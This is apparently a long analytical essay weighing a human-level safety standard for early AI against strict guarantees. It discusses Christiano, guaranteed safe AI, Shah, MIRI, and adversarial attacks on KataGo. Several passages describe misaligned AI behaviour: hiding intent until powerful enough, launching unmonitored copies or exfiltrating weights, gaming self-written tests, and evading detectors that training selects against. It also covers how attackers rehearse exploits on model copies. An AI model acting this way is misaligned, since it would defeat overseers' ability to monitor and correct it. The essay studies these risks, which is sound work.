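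### Why reliability is not security

Christiano defined security as the difficulty of finding an input on which the system behaves badly. The share of inputs that are bad is a less useful measure, because even a tiny share is too many if an attacker can find one in an afternoon. If finding a bad input would take more computing power than anyone has, it hardly matters in practice that such inputs exist.

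He treated reliability as a separate problem. A reliable system seldom fails through bad luck, and repetition can make a system more reliable. Suppose that each run of an AI fails with a probability of 1%, whatever the input, and that the runs are independent. The operator runs it three times and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two runs fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

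Taking the majority of three runs, instead of relying on one, lowers the failure rate from 1% to about 0.03%. Taking the majority of three such majorities, which needs nine runs, lowers it to about one in 3.75 million.

Christiano needed something like this because he hoped to build capable AI by combining many weaker agents, which compounds their mistakes. If a task has ten parts that each fail 1% of the time, and any one failure spoils the whole, the task fails almost 10% of the time.

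Voting stops working when an attacker chooses the input, because the failure rate on that input may be nothing like 1%.

| Chance that one run fails on this input | Chance that the majority of three fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

If a single run is more likely than not to fail on some input, voting makes matters worse.

Two support agents could both fail on 1% of tickets in testing, but for different reasons. The unlucky agent has a 1% chance of failing on any ticket, while the flawed agent always fails on the same 1% of tickets and handles the rest correctly. Testers who look only at the average can't tell them apart. A majority vote among three copies reduces the unlucky agent's failure rate to 0.03% but leaves the flawed agent's at 1%. Someone who attacks the flawed agent with random tickets will find a bad one after about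 a hundred tries, and can then reuse it to make the agent fail every time. The Go programs with a blind spot were flawed in this way, and three copies voting on each move would all have had it.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the runs being independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask whether failures are independent in defence in depth, the strategy of combining several alignment techniques because no single one guarantees safety. Each technique fails under some conditions. If several fail under the same conditions, combining them gives much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

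Voting can also fail when there is no attacker, because open-ended tasks have many good answers and three sound runs may give three different ones. In Christiano's example, an AI picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the runs cannot recognise each other's good answers, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. His scheme therefore had the runs discuss the question, propose one action each and vote on which proposals they approved of. It assumed the runs were about equally able, since a single brilliant and malicious run could sway the other two.

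Security amplification was meant to protect against bad inputs, as voting protects against random failures. The aim was to combine copies of an AI into a system whose weaknesses are much harder to find, train a new AI to imitate that system, and repeat. Christiano proposed splitting the work so that no copy would see the whole input. Suppose that the AI fails badly whenever it reads a certain phrase. In the amplified system, one copy sees only that there is a sentence made up of several words, and other copies each hold one word and answer questions about it. Together they work out what the sentence means, although none of them has read the phrase. Instead of just sending the phrase, an attacker has to create a situation in which the system is likely to put it together itself, even though its copies deliberately vary what they write. The defenders never need to know what the phrase is, which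 is meant to answer Dai's point about smarter adversaries.

Christiano presented this as a plausible hope. He was less sure how to deal with an argument that wrongly persuades the AI, since some copy eventually has to judge the argument. The method would remove only weaknesses that the AI had learned from people, not any that training itself had introduced. He later added that he still found the general approach plausible but splitting up the input could not work on its own. When a reader asked some years later why hardly anyone still discussed the idea, one reply was that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents wouldn't necessarily behave well.

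### Guaranteed safe AI

The other way Dai mentioned of making a system secure is to prove that it is. The most developed version of this for AI is the programme that Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a system's safety. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that bridge builders once lacked the theory that makes bridges seem easy today, and about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years.

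The proposal has three parts. A *world model* mathematically describes how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A *safety specification* defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the model. It produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, which others can audit.

For the agent that looks after a company's servers, the world model would describe how each command changes the servers, backups and permissions. The specification might require that every customer's data can be restored within an hour. If the agent proposed deleting and rebuilding an environment, the verifier would block the command unless it could show that no sequence of events allowed by the model would leave the data beyond recovery. The verifier would apply the same test whatever led the agent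 to propose the command, including a prompt injection. The developers could keep using a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier would need to check only the network's outputs.

Such a proof covers only what its model and specification cover. The verifier in this example would let the agent email the customer list to a stranger, because the specification covers restoring data, not keeping it secret. If the real backups have been failing silently for a month, the verifier may also approve a disastrous command.

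Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case of error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for *n* steps according to the model, then the AI is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this guarantees about 90% after 100 steps and about 37% after 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the model can be wrong no more than about once in 100,000 steps. The guarantee also requires the error rate to stay within ε on the steps the AI actually takes, and an attacker would steer the AI towards steps where the model is wrong. Attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not include.

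### The critics

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the paper, collects the main objections and relies especially on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson's central complaint is that proofs about the physical world are proofs about simplified and uncertain models of it. He says engineers could guarantee that the Perseverance rover's landing software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. He adds that modelling a physical system requires detailed data about its starting state. He thinks any guarantees for AI in the physical world would hold at best for short periods. He would find the advocates' claims much more reasonable if they promised only rough estimates, like those structural engineers make when they model forces and estimate tolerances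 in buildings.

The co-author answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If it does, any safety proof that relies only on that fact will hold. The modeller can therefore be cautious and allow for more possibilities than will occur. A monitor can compare the running system with the model and switch to a simpler backup controller when they differ. Guarantees that cover only a short period are also useful, if the system has to pass verification again before each new period and otherwise shuts down safely.

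This answer is convincing for machinery but much less so for people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how to produce a cautious but reliable model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a range of behaviour for each person and that safety be required across the whole range. But if the range includes everything a clever manipulator could talk someone into, the verifier may have to block almost any conversation.

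Another objection is that proving a program secure doesn't prove it harmless to other systems. A commenter on Dickson's essay thinks programmers could eventually prove that software does what they want whatever input it receives, which would protect it against a large class of attacks. Proving that the software won't damage something elsewhere is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server elsewhere on the internet, so the proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world can break. The commenter knows of no technique that comes close to this, and expects the problem to be far worse in biology than in software.

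If this is right, strict guarantees are more realistic for the systems around an AI than for the AI's conduct. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, seems to agree at least about priorities. When a commenter on Dickson's essay asked whether Omohundro hoped to prove that a brain-like system would always act safely, he said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks, with software, cryptography and hardware that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break. He would let an untrusted AI design such systems if it supplied a proof with each design, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Another commenter called this a partial solution at best, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure.

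Robin Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental. Young reports a proof, in work still under way, that even simplified forms of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Omohundro answers a similar objection, that no procedure can verify every possible program, by saying that engineers can design their programs to be easy to verify. This works for software that people design, but nobody designs the inside of a large neural network in that sense.

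### How far verification has come

Engineers already use formal models for aircraft controllers and railways. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees of even fairly simple properties of ordinary software took highly specialised labour, most of which they hoped AI would take over. Omohundro cited experts who forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which he thought would greatly increase the use of such proofs. Better theorem provers make the verifier easier to build, but somebody still has to define harm and check that the world model matches the world.

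Proofs about neural networks themselves are much further from practical use. Longterm Wiki's *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI*, updated in January 2026, says that verification could handle networks with about a million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest models had more than a trillion. A language model wrote that summary, so the figures are rough at best. The gap would rule out a plan to verify the network directly, but would be less of a problem for a plan to verify each action.

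The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a method between testing and proof. Its researchers want to estimate from a model's internal workings how often it would fail catastrophically, without having to see it fail. Ordinary testing relies on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles what testers have seen, and ARC tries never to assume this about a model or any part of one. One of its best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network on random inputs more efficiently than running the network on samples. ARC measures the algorithm's accuracy across networks with random parameters.

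A trained model is not random, so ARC has to describe the structure that training has put into it. A researcher at ARC acknowledges that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that it has spent very little time on realistic inputs or on defining what behaviour to aim for. ARC expects to have to watch a model throughout training, because most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Even if everything worked, the result would be a probability of failure for a described range of inputs, and an outside attacker might choose an input outside that range.

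### Grades of assurance

Assurance comes in degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts of their framework separately, and their scale for the verifier runs from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the developer does | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no quantitative check | Nothing measurable |
| 1–3 | Runs improvised, standard or partly randomised tests | How the system does on those tests |
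| 4–5 | Uses a tool that searches for failures, at level 5 with access to the system's internals | Whether this search finds any |
| 6–7 | Uses a method that would cover every input if it ran forever | An estimate that improves with computing power, with no firm limit at any given time |
| 8 | Uses such a method and knows how fast it covers the inputs | How much remains unchecked |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the chance of failure, possibly zero | A limit that holds if the world model does |
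| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to check | The same limit, open to human inspection |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need level 8 or above on its scale for verification. Its scale for world models runs from 0, where the developer has none, through 3, where human experts have fully audited the model, to 5, where the system is safe in every possible world and needs no model. For specifications, level 1 is the intuition of human judges, level 3 is a handwritten rule for some limited property, and level 7 covers everything that people might want in any context. A high grade on one scale can't make up for a low grade on another. For example, a level 10 proof that an agent never deletes a database doesn't show that the agent won't leak it.

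An AI system is therefore "without strict guarantees" against some harm if its developer's evidence reaches no higher than level 7, or if the proof relies on a world model or specification that omits the harm. This covers practices from trying a few prompts to spending months on an automated search for failures inside the network. Anthropic's 2025 plan for an early system with expert ability falls within this range. It assumes that some known technique could reveal that a system is dangerously misaligned before the system causes unrecoverable harm, though not necessarily before deployment.

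Employers are in the same position with their staff. An interview is an improvised test and a professional exam is a standard one, so passing them would put an engineer at level 1 or 2 on this scale.

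## The case for a human-level standard in the early stages

The short version of the argument for the human-level standard leaves out two claims: that developers can avoid creating an adversary, and that strict guarantees are expensive. With both included, the argument goes like this:

1. A system no abler than a person can do about as much harm as a person with the same access.
2. Institutions already manage that much harm.
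3. AI will fail in survivable ways before it can fail in unsurvivable ones, and developers will correct the causes.
4. Developers can avoid creating a powerful adversary, so they do not yet need a defence against one.
5. Insisting on guarantees costs time and benefits.

Therefore developers should hold early AI systems to the human-level standard and leave strict guarantees for later.

Rohin Shah has argued for more of these claims than most people have, though he has never clearly endorsed all five. In August 2019, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, he explained his optimism to AI Impacts, a research group, in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, when he was at Google DeepMind, and the nonprofit 80,000 Hours released the interview on its podcast in June 2026. Shah said he was speaking only for himself, but he also described his employer's plans.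 The interview took place before the 2026 incidents with AI agents, so his predictions do not take them into account.

### How much harm, and who deals with it

Shah told AI Impacts he would be surprised if the first human-level AI gave anyone "anything close to a decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. He thought an AI a thousand times more capable than a person might, though he wasn't sure about that figure.

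In the later interview he said that an AI inside Google trying to take over would probably need to run somewhere without monitoring. It could start a copy of itself that nobody knew about, or send its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to computers outside the company, which would mean getting past Google's security. A dishonest employee trying to steal the weights would face much the same obstacles.

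Both remarks are about AI taking over. The argument also includes the claim that an AI will cause about as much everyday harm as a person, such as deleted databases and leaked customer records. This is plausible if harm depends only on skill and access. It is less plausible if one flaw can affect thousands of copies, or if outsiders can find and exploit that flaw. The claim would be false if AI agents kept causing damage that human colleagues with the same permissions and at least as much skill could not have caused.

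Shah is more cautious about institutions than the argument requires. The summary of an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, lists "planes don't crash" among three observations that make him a little more optimistic. Aviation shows that people can make a complicated and dangerous technology very reliable, but it is an odd precedent for a modest standard because they did it with demanding ones.

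Shah also wants new institutions. When Wiblin suggested that governments could supervise AI companies as central banks supervise commercial banks, with well-paid experts constantly checking the books, Shah said this was almost exactly what he would want. He worries that governments will be slow to use AI and so will fall behind the companies they are supposed to watch. He seems to believe that institutions could manage the harm if someone built them up, whereas the argument is that they already can. Another reason for doubt is the computer scientist Boaz Barak's worry, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, that societies have little experience with AI's failings.

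If courts, auditors and security teams fell steadily behind in investigating and correcting incidents, that would be good evidence against the claim about institutions, even if each AI agent were as careful as the person it replaced.

### Survivable failures first

Shah is optimistic mainly because he expects AI to progress gradually, becoming twice as capable as a person before it becomes three times as capable, and three times before four times. In 2019 he estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it, though he called the figure extremely rough. If AI instead went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he put the chance of disaster at perhaps 70% or more, but he had even less confidence in that number.

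He expected gradual progress to help because AI would fail in smaller ways first, and researchers would learn from those failures. He knew that others expected researchers to fix only the symptoms and carry on, but he gave fairness as a counterexample. After people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, a great deal of research on the problem followed. This shows that researchers respond to visible problems, but not that they removed the causes.

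Deception is a harder case. Shah thought that if an AI caused extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people, since they would switch off an AI that openly worked against them. He expected less capable AIs to attempt deception earlier and get caught, because someone would ask why the AI had withheld information. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts suggested that developers might mistake the deception for an ordinary error and release a more powerful version. Shah said he had no particular argument against this possibility.

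By December 2025 Shah was taking this possibility more seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI might avoid doing anything suspicious until it had the power to succeed, and that safety methods would have to work against this strategy. Behavioural tests can't help much here. If well-meaning AIs and AIs biding their time would both always pass, someone who saw a 5% chance of the second kind before the tests should still see a 5% chance afterwards. He also gave the good behaviour of today's models little weight as evidence, since they do not yet raise the problems that worry him, such as overseeing an AI whose arguments people can no longer follow. He still expected developers to see many of the underlying difficulties early enough to work on them.

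Shah's description of how companies fix problems has also become less encouraging. A model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else. So when a problem appears after release, the company mostly adjusts filters around the model rather than the model itself. This is rather close to the patching Shah had hoped researchers would avoid. A filter can give them time to find the cause of a problem, but also makes finding it less urgent. Shah said that companies do care about safety but can make only a few improvements at a time, so outsiders should perhaps think of them as apathetic.

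### What gradual progress has to mean

DeepMind's plan for more capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also relies on gradual progress. Shah, its first author, told 80,000 Hours that the "approximate continuity assumption" means AI improves fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and labour. It may not improve smoothly over time, because AI that does AI research could supply a huge amount of extra labour within a few months. A co-author discusses the plan in AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025).

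This assumption lets DeepMind prepare for the problems it expects over the next three months to five years without first solving every problem that superhuman AI might bring. If DeepMind is unprepared for the next stage, Shah said, it might slow down, pause or talk to governments. DeepMind also sets its warning thresholds below the level of ability it considers dangerous, so a model that scored well below a threshold last month is unlikely to have become dangerous since. The assumption applies only to a model's abilities, not to its tendency to misbehave.

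Whether progress is smooth over time or only smooth in inputs matters a great deal for correcting failures. Suppose that, at today's pace, some kind of failure would become unsurvivable 24 months after its first serious but survivable occurrence. If correcting the cause takes six months (four for research, and two for managers, auditors and officials to agree on what to do), the developers have 18 months to spare.

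Now suppose AI makes progress ten times as fast. The 24 months shrink to 2.4 months. Research on the correction also speeds up tenfold and takes 0.4 months, but people still need two months to agree. The correction takes 2.4 months in total, so the developers have no time to spare. This could happen even without a sudden jump in ability.

Shah accepts much of this. He thinks AI would speed up technical safety research about as much as other AI research, because the two are so similar, but he is much less confident that it would speed up governance.

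Paul Christiano has become far more worried about the speed of AI development. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longtime believer that AI would develop relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. But when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought AI might fully automate AI research within several months, or might take several years to do so.

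According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano believes that full automation could bring more progress in algorithms in six months than there has been in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be around 18 times the average pace of those years, and in the example above, ten times was already too fast. Christiano may still expect progress to be smooth in Shah's sense, since a feedback loop can speed up smoothly, but he no longer seems to expect that people will have time to respond.

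Others expect a change in kind as well as speed. In June 2026 the researcher behind Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, told Tom Reed that he expected a crucial "phase shift" as models surpassed human intelligence. If he is right, methods that developers perfected on early systems might stop working when they matter most.

A severe failure with no milder one of the same kind before it would seriously undermine the claim about survivable failures. A more modest test is whether failures recur after developers say they have fixed them. Shah said in 2019 that case studies of how AI researchers deal with problems could change his mind, and the incidents of 2026 provide some.

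### Can developers avoid creating an adversary?

Ben Pace's 2019 post began by distinguishing AI from other engineering. Badly made software mostly breaks or does something stupid, but a badly made AI might pursue the wrong goal with great skill. Pace compared such an AI to a bridge that searches for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers, and later brings down all the other bridges.

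To show that a useful system need not be secure, he imagined a prison that puts its inmates to work. The guards start watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The work improves, but the prisoners who were digging a tunnel in block 17 dig another in block 18. Similarly, tools for looking inside an AI might help developers get better work out of it, while hostile reasoning continues where the tools can't detect it.

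Shah agreed that developers would need security against a powerful adversary, but he thought they could avoid building one. In his view, they should first try to make an AI that wants to do what its operators want. If that fails, they could keep AI from becoming too powerful, or not build it at all. He saw defending against a hostile and much more powerful AI as a last resort.

He did think that developers would need something resembling security. If they relied on a detector to spot hostile aims as these emerged, it would have to be very reliable, because a hostile AI that slipped through would be hard to correct. But nobody would be trying to fool the detector at that point, so he thought developers needed a very low failure rate in the absence of an adversary.

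Suppose that one training run in 100 produces a hostile AI, and that the detector misses one hostile AI in 100. Then one run in 10,000 produces an undetected hostile AI. That may be good enough if the misses are random. But if the AI has learned how the detector works and can choose how to appear, the detector may miss it every time, which would bring the rate back to one in 100.

But a detector can lose its value before any AI tries to fool it, as Shah himself pointed out in his summary of Pace's argument. If developers use the detector during training and keep changing the AI until it passes, they favour whatever kinds of hostile reasoning the detector misses. They then learn very little from checking the finished AI with the same detector. So Shah's answer works best if developers keep some of their tests out of training.

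Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the exchange had misidentified where the two sides disagreed. He said that MIRI doesn't want to fight a powerful adversary either, and that Yudkowsky also wants to prevent one from arising but doubts that this is easy. Even if Yudkowsky suspected it was easy, he would not want a safety plan to rely on that. Bensinger quoted his colleague Nate Soares, who thought that an AI searching hard for a solution could, without meaning any harm, stumble into the kind of strange situation that an attacker creates on purpose. The security mindset is supposed to help developers prevent this.

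Shah said this helped him understand MIRI's position. He still hoped that unforeseen failures would first occur on a survivable scale. He also doubted that a capable AI would look much like the single-minded maximiser in MIRI's examples, because an AI that ignored common sense would fail at ordinary tasks long before it reached human level. An AI that was unsure of its goal would have less reason to seek extreme outcomes, since these are good for very few goals. It would also not be hard for an AI to learn that people don't want to die. These reasons to expect less danger depend on how training turns out.

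### Shah's later answer

In his later interview, Shah said that developers reward a model for completing tasks that last perhaps a week, or a month at most. He expected this to teach the model to cheat when it benefits from cheating within that time. Planning to take over the world requires much longer-term ambitions. He said those might still develop, but he didn't think they were the most likely result.

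He also described a DeepMind method that removes one incentive to cheat. For example, an AI might have to write tests for a program and then write the program. In ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the earlier step of writing them, so the AI may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. In DeepMind's method, an overseer rewards the tests according to how good they look when the AI writes them, without seeing what happens later. The AI then gains nothing from making them easy, even if the overseer would never have spotted the trick. However, the overseer may also give low marks to a brilliant step that it doesn't understand, so a version of the Go program AlphaGo trained this way on human judgement might never have learned to beat people.

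This is a good example of what Shah meant by avoiding an adversary, though it covers only one kind of cheating and he wasn't sure when companies would need it. Besides avoiding an adversary, he wants DeepMind to treat AI agents inside the company as untrusted insiders. Each agent would have a separate identity from the employee using it and would have to justify each permission it asked for. A monitor would read the agent's written reasoning and refer anything suspicious to a person.

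Companies already use some of these precautions against dishonest staff, so they fit the human-level standard fairly well. But Shah thinks models may well never have hostile aims and still wants defences in case they do, whereas the argument is that developers do not yet need any.

Christiano is less hopeful about training. According to Raj, he thinks it could reward agents for undermining human control, seeking power and hiding what they are doing, and that recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical worry. Shah has said he would change his mind if an audit caught an AI planting a security hole that it meant to use later to copy itself out of the company, which he would take as very important evidence. Such a finding would also come close to refuting the claim that developers can avoid creating an adversary, at least with current methods.

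### The omnipotence test

Arbital's *non-adversarial principle* is that an AI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. An AI that is looking for a way out of its box violates the principle, no matter how strong the box is, because its developers are using computing power to run a search that will hurt them if it succeeds. Arbital compares this to building a toaster and then adding a small refrigerator to cool the toast.

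The *omnipotence test* applies the principle to a design by considering what would happen if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the results would be bad, Arbital counts this as a bug, even if the AI will never have such power. A design can pass if the AI would stop and ask its users before doing anything destructive.

An agent's goal might be to reduce the number of alarms on a company's servers. With ordinary permissions, it repairs faults because it has no other way to reduce the alarms. With unlimited power, it might switch off every alarm or get rid of the customers whose traffic sets them off, so it fails the omnipotence test. It can still meet the human-level standard, which concerns the harm it causes in its actual job.

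Most people would probably fail the omnipotence test too, but employers still hire them because employees have limited abilities and access. The human-level standard lets developers rely on the same limits for AI, which the omnipotence test is designed to prevent.

Bensinger made such a strict demand because developers might accidentally end up with a much more powerful AI than they intended. Shah agreed that, other things being equal, a design that stayed safe even then would be better. But he expected such a design to take a lot more time and effort, and said it was an empirical question whether the world could spare them. He also thought it would be very hard to get everyone to wait for it. People might agree not to build an AI that would probably kill them, but they were unlikely to give up one that looked safe on all the evidence and would fail only if it became unexpectedly powerful.

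The test seems too strict as a condition for releasing early systems. Nobody can make an AI omnipotent and watch what it does, and nobody understands large neural networks well enough to work out what would happen, so the condition would rule out every existing general-purpose AI. The test is more useful as a question to ask about a goal before giving it to an agent. Asking it takes a few minutes and would expose the problem with the alarms.

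### The cost of waiting

Shah's example of fairness also bears on whether to delay deployment. Companies kept using AI systems while researchers worked on making them fairer, and he thought this was right for society because the benefits outweighed the harm. People whom the systems treated unfairly may disagree, since they bore much of that harm. But the harm was limited, and people could study it while the systems were in use.

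He has two further reasons for not insisting on guarantees. First, in 2019 he described proving that an AI was aligned or beneficial as "basically impossible". If he is right, requiring such a proof would mean waiting indefinitely. Second, a strict rule may require the wrong thing. Two or three years before his interview with 80,000 Hours, people in the field liked the idea of training models on more AI alignment research so that the models could help with it. By the time of the interview, many wanted to remove that material because it might teach a model how to play a malicious AI or get around its developers' precautions. A company that had committed to the earlier advice would have had to keep following it. This is a strong objection to fixing methods in advance, but a weaker one to fixing the level of safety they must reach.

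Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the size of the harm it might prevent:

value of waiting = reduction in the probability of the harm × size of the harm − benefits lost

Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits of $10 billion a year, and a security guarantee would take five years, so waiting for it costs $50 billion. If the worst accident would cost $5 billion and the guarantee makes it ten percentage points less likely, waiting prevents only $500 million in expected losses, far less than it costs. If the worst accident would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, waiting breaks even if the guarantee makes the accident just 0.05 percentage points less likely.

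The drawbacks of delay are therefore a good argument for the human-level standard only if the possible harm is limited, which the claims about human-level ability and survivable failures are meant to show. This argument can't make up for a flaw in either claim, and it would be much weaker if guarantees became easy to produce, for example because AI could write and check the proofs.

Shah raised one downside of waiting that could be as serious as a catastrophe, which is that AI might reduce other threats to humanity's survival. If having the AI would lower those risks by 0.1 percentage points a year, a five-year wait would forgo a reduction of half a percentage point. The guarantee would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to be worth the wait. Nobody has reliable figures for either reduction.

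Shah does not oppose all pauses. He told 80,000 Hours that developers should work out whether each further increase in scale is safe, and that so far the answer was yes. If it ever became no, the evidence would help persuade other people to stop. Christiano thinks that point has already arrived for at least part of the work. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he said AI companies should stop their work on algorithms "right now". His 10% estimate of takeover risk is one researcher's judgement, but it doesn't have to be very accurate to matter. In the example above, if an AI takeover did only $100 trillion of damage and the true risk were 1%, removing a tenth of that risk would be worth $100 billion, twice the cost of a five-year wait.

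## Why copies, shared flaws and attackers upset the comparison with a person

The argument for the human-level standard starts from the claim that a system no more capable than a person can do about as much harm as a person with the same access. That seems roughly right for one AI doing one job, but a developer that has trained a capable model can run as many copies as its computers allow. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, points out that copying a model's parameters immediately spreads its skills, without the slow and costly teaching that people need. Copying the parameters also copies the model's flaws.

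Even a single copy may be able to draw on more information than a person of the same ability. In Sohl-Dickstein's example, an AI assistant could read every email and calendar entry its user had ever received, which even the most dedicated human assistant could not do. Someone who tricked the AI could therefore extract far more information than they could from the human assistant, even if the AI's judgement was no worse.

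### One flaw in ten million copies

Suppose ten million copies of an AI agent work for companies, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a serious breach, such as handing a customer database to a criminal. On average, the copies would cause ten breaches a year.

The average number of failures is the same whether the copies fail separately or together. Copies that fail separately do so for their own reasons, as people mostly do (one employee has debts, another gets careless when tired). Copies fail together when they all share one flaw, which here has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being set off in all of them.

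| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of breaches a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no breach | About 1 in 22,000 | 999,999 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of more than 30 breaches in a year | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Breaches in a bad year | 20 to 30 | 10 million |

The formula for total harm (decisions × failure rate × harm per failure) gives the same result for both columns, so an AI whose copies all share a flaw could meet the human-level standard per decision, per role and in total.

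Ten million breaches in a week would probably do more than ten million times as much harm as one, so the second column is worse even for someone who cares only about average harm. Security firms, courts and backup services can deal with ten breaches a year that arrive one at a time, while the rest of the economy carries on, but they could not deal with ten million in a week. The claim that institutions already manage this much harm therefore fails in the second column, even though they could easily handle the average number of breaches.

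A clean record is also misleading when copies share a flaw, because any given year will almost certainly pass without a breach. If the flaws were independent, nearly every year would bring a few breaches for investigators to learn from. After one year in which ten million copies cause no breach, the rule of three would put the yearly failure rate below three in ten million, but the true rate is more than three times as high. The rule fails because ten million copies with one shared flaw amount to a single trial. This also weakens the hope that AI will fail in survivable ways first, because the first failure may be the largest.

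Real cases lie between the two columns. People also share weaknesses, because colleagues learn from the same manuals and fall for the same scams. And copies of an AI differ in their instructions, their permissions and the work they receive, so a flaw triggered only by an unusual support ticket affects only the copies that read one. The objection depends only on copies of one model being much more alike than employees are, which is hard to doubt.

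Shared flaws also weaken some precautions that companies take with people. After the Kiro outage, AWS began requiring peer review for changes to live systems. If the reviewer is another copy of the agent that proposed the change, it may well miss the same problem, just as voting among copies does not remove a blind spot they share.

### Practising on a copy

The one-in-a-million figure treats breaches as chance events, but an attacker can search for a method that works. An attacker who wants to trick a particular engineer can practise only on that engineer, who becomes suspicious and may warn colleagues if the first phone call goes badly. With an AI agent, the attacker can often open an account with the same model, or download it, and test attacks there without the target company seeing the failed attempts.

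Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.632

or about 63%. After 3,000 attempts it is 95%, which is the rule of three seen from the attacker's side.

A careful engineer might also have a 0.1% chance of falling for a given phone call, but nobody gets to call the same engineer a thousand times. Scammers can still benefit from repetition by calling a thousand different people, but any of them might report the call, and fooling one person gives the scammer only that person's access. An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them. If each attempt costs a dollar and the attacker needs 3,000 to find an attack that works on ten million copies, the search costs 0.03 cents per copy. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad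 input. By that measure, this AI is much less secure than the engineer, although the two do equally well against a single attempt.

The calculation is rough because some attacks would never work however often someone tried them, while a skilled attacker learns from each failure and needs fewer attempts. A company that hosts its own model can also look for suspicious patterns and close the accounts behind them, but not if the attacker has downloaded the model.

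People may have undiscovered weaknesses like these. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that experiments on people are too expensive, and the brain too hard to inspect, for anyone to find the weaknesses easily. If so, an engineer is hard to attack partly because attackers cannot copy the engineer.

### What happened in Go

The clearest demonstration comes from the Go programs with a blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it had learned by playing and so had faced an opponent in every game.

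The researchers trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position it liked, but could not see the numbers inside. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than before, the attacker still won 72% of games. Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go.

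The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Repairs have been disappointing. Wang and colleagues had first found a simpler weakness, using 0.13% of KataGo's training budget, and had blocked it with a fixed rule. They then searched the repaired program again and found the more serious one. KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of that second weakness to the program's training.

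*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of its games after extra training that took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The researchers then put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. It rarely lost to attackers it had faced before, but a new one with less than 5% of its computing power beat it in 81% of games. They also built a program on a different kind of neural network, and it had the same type of weakness.

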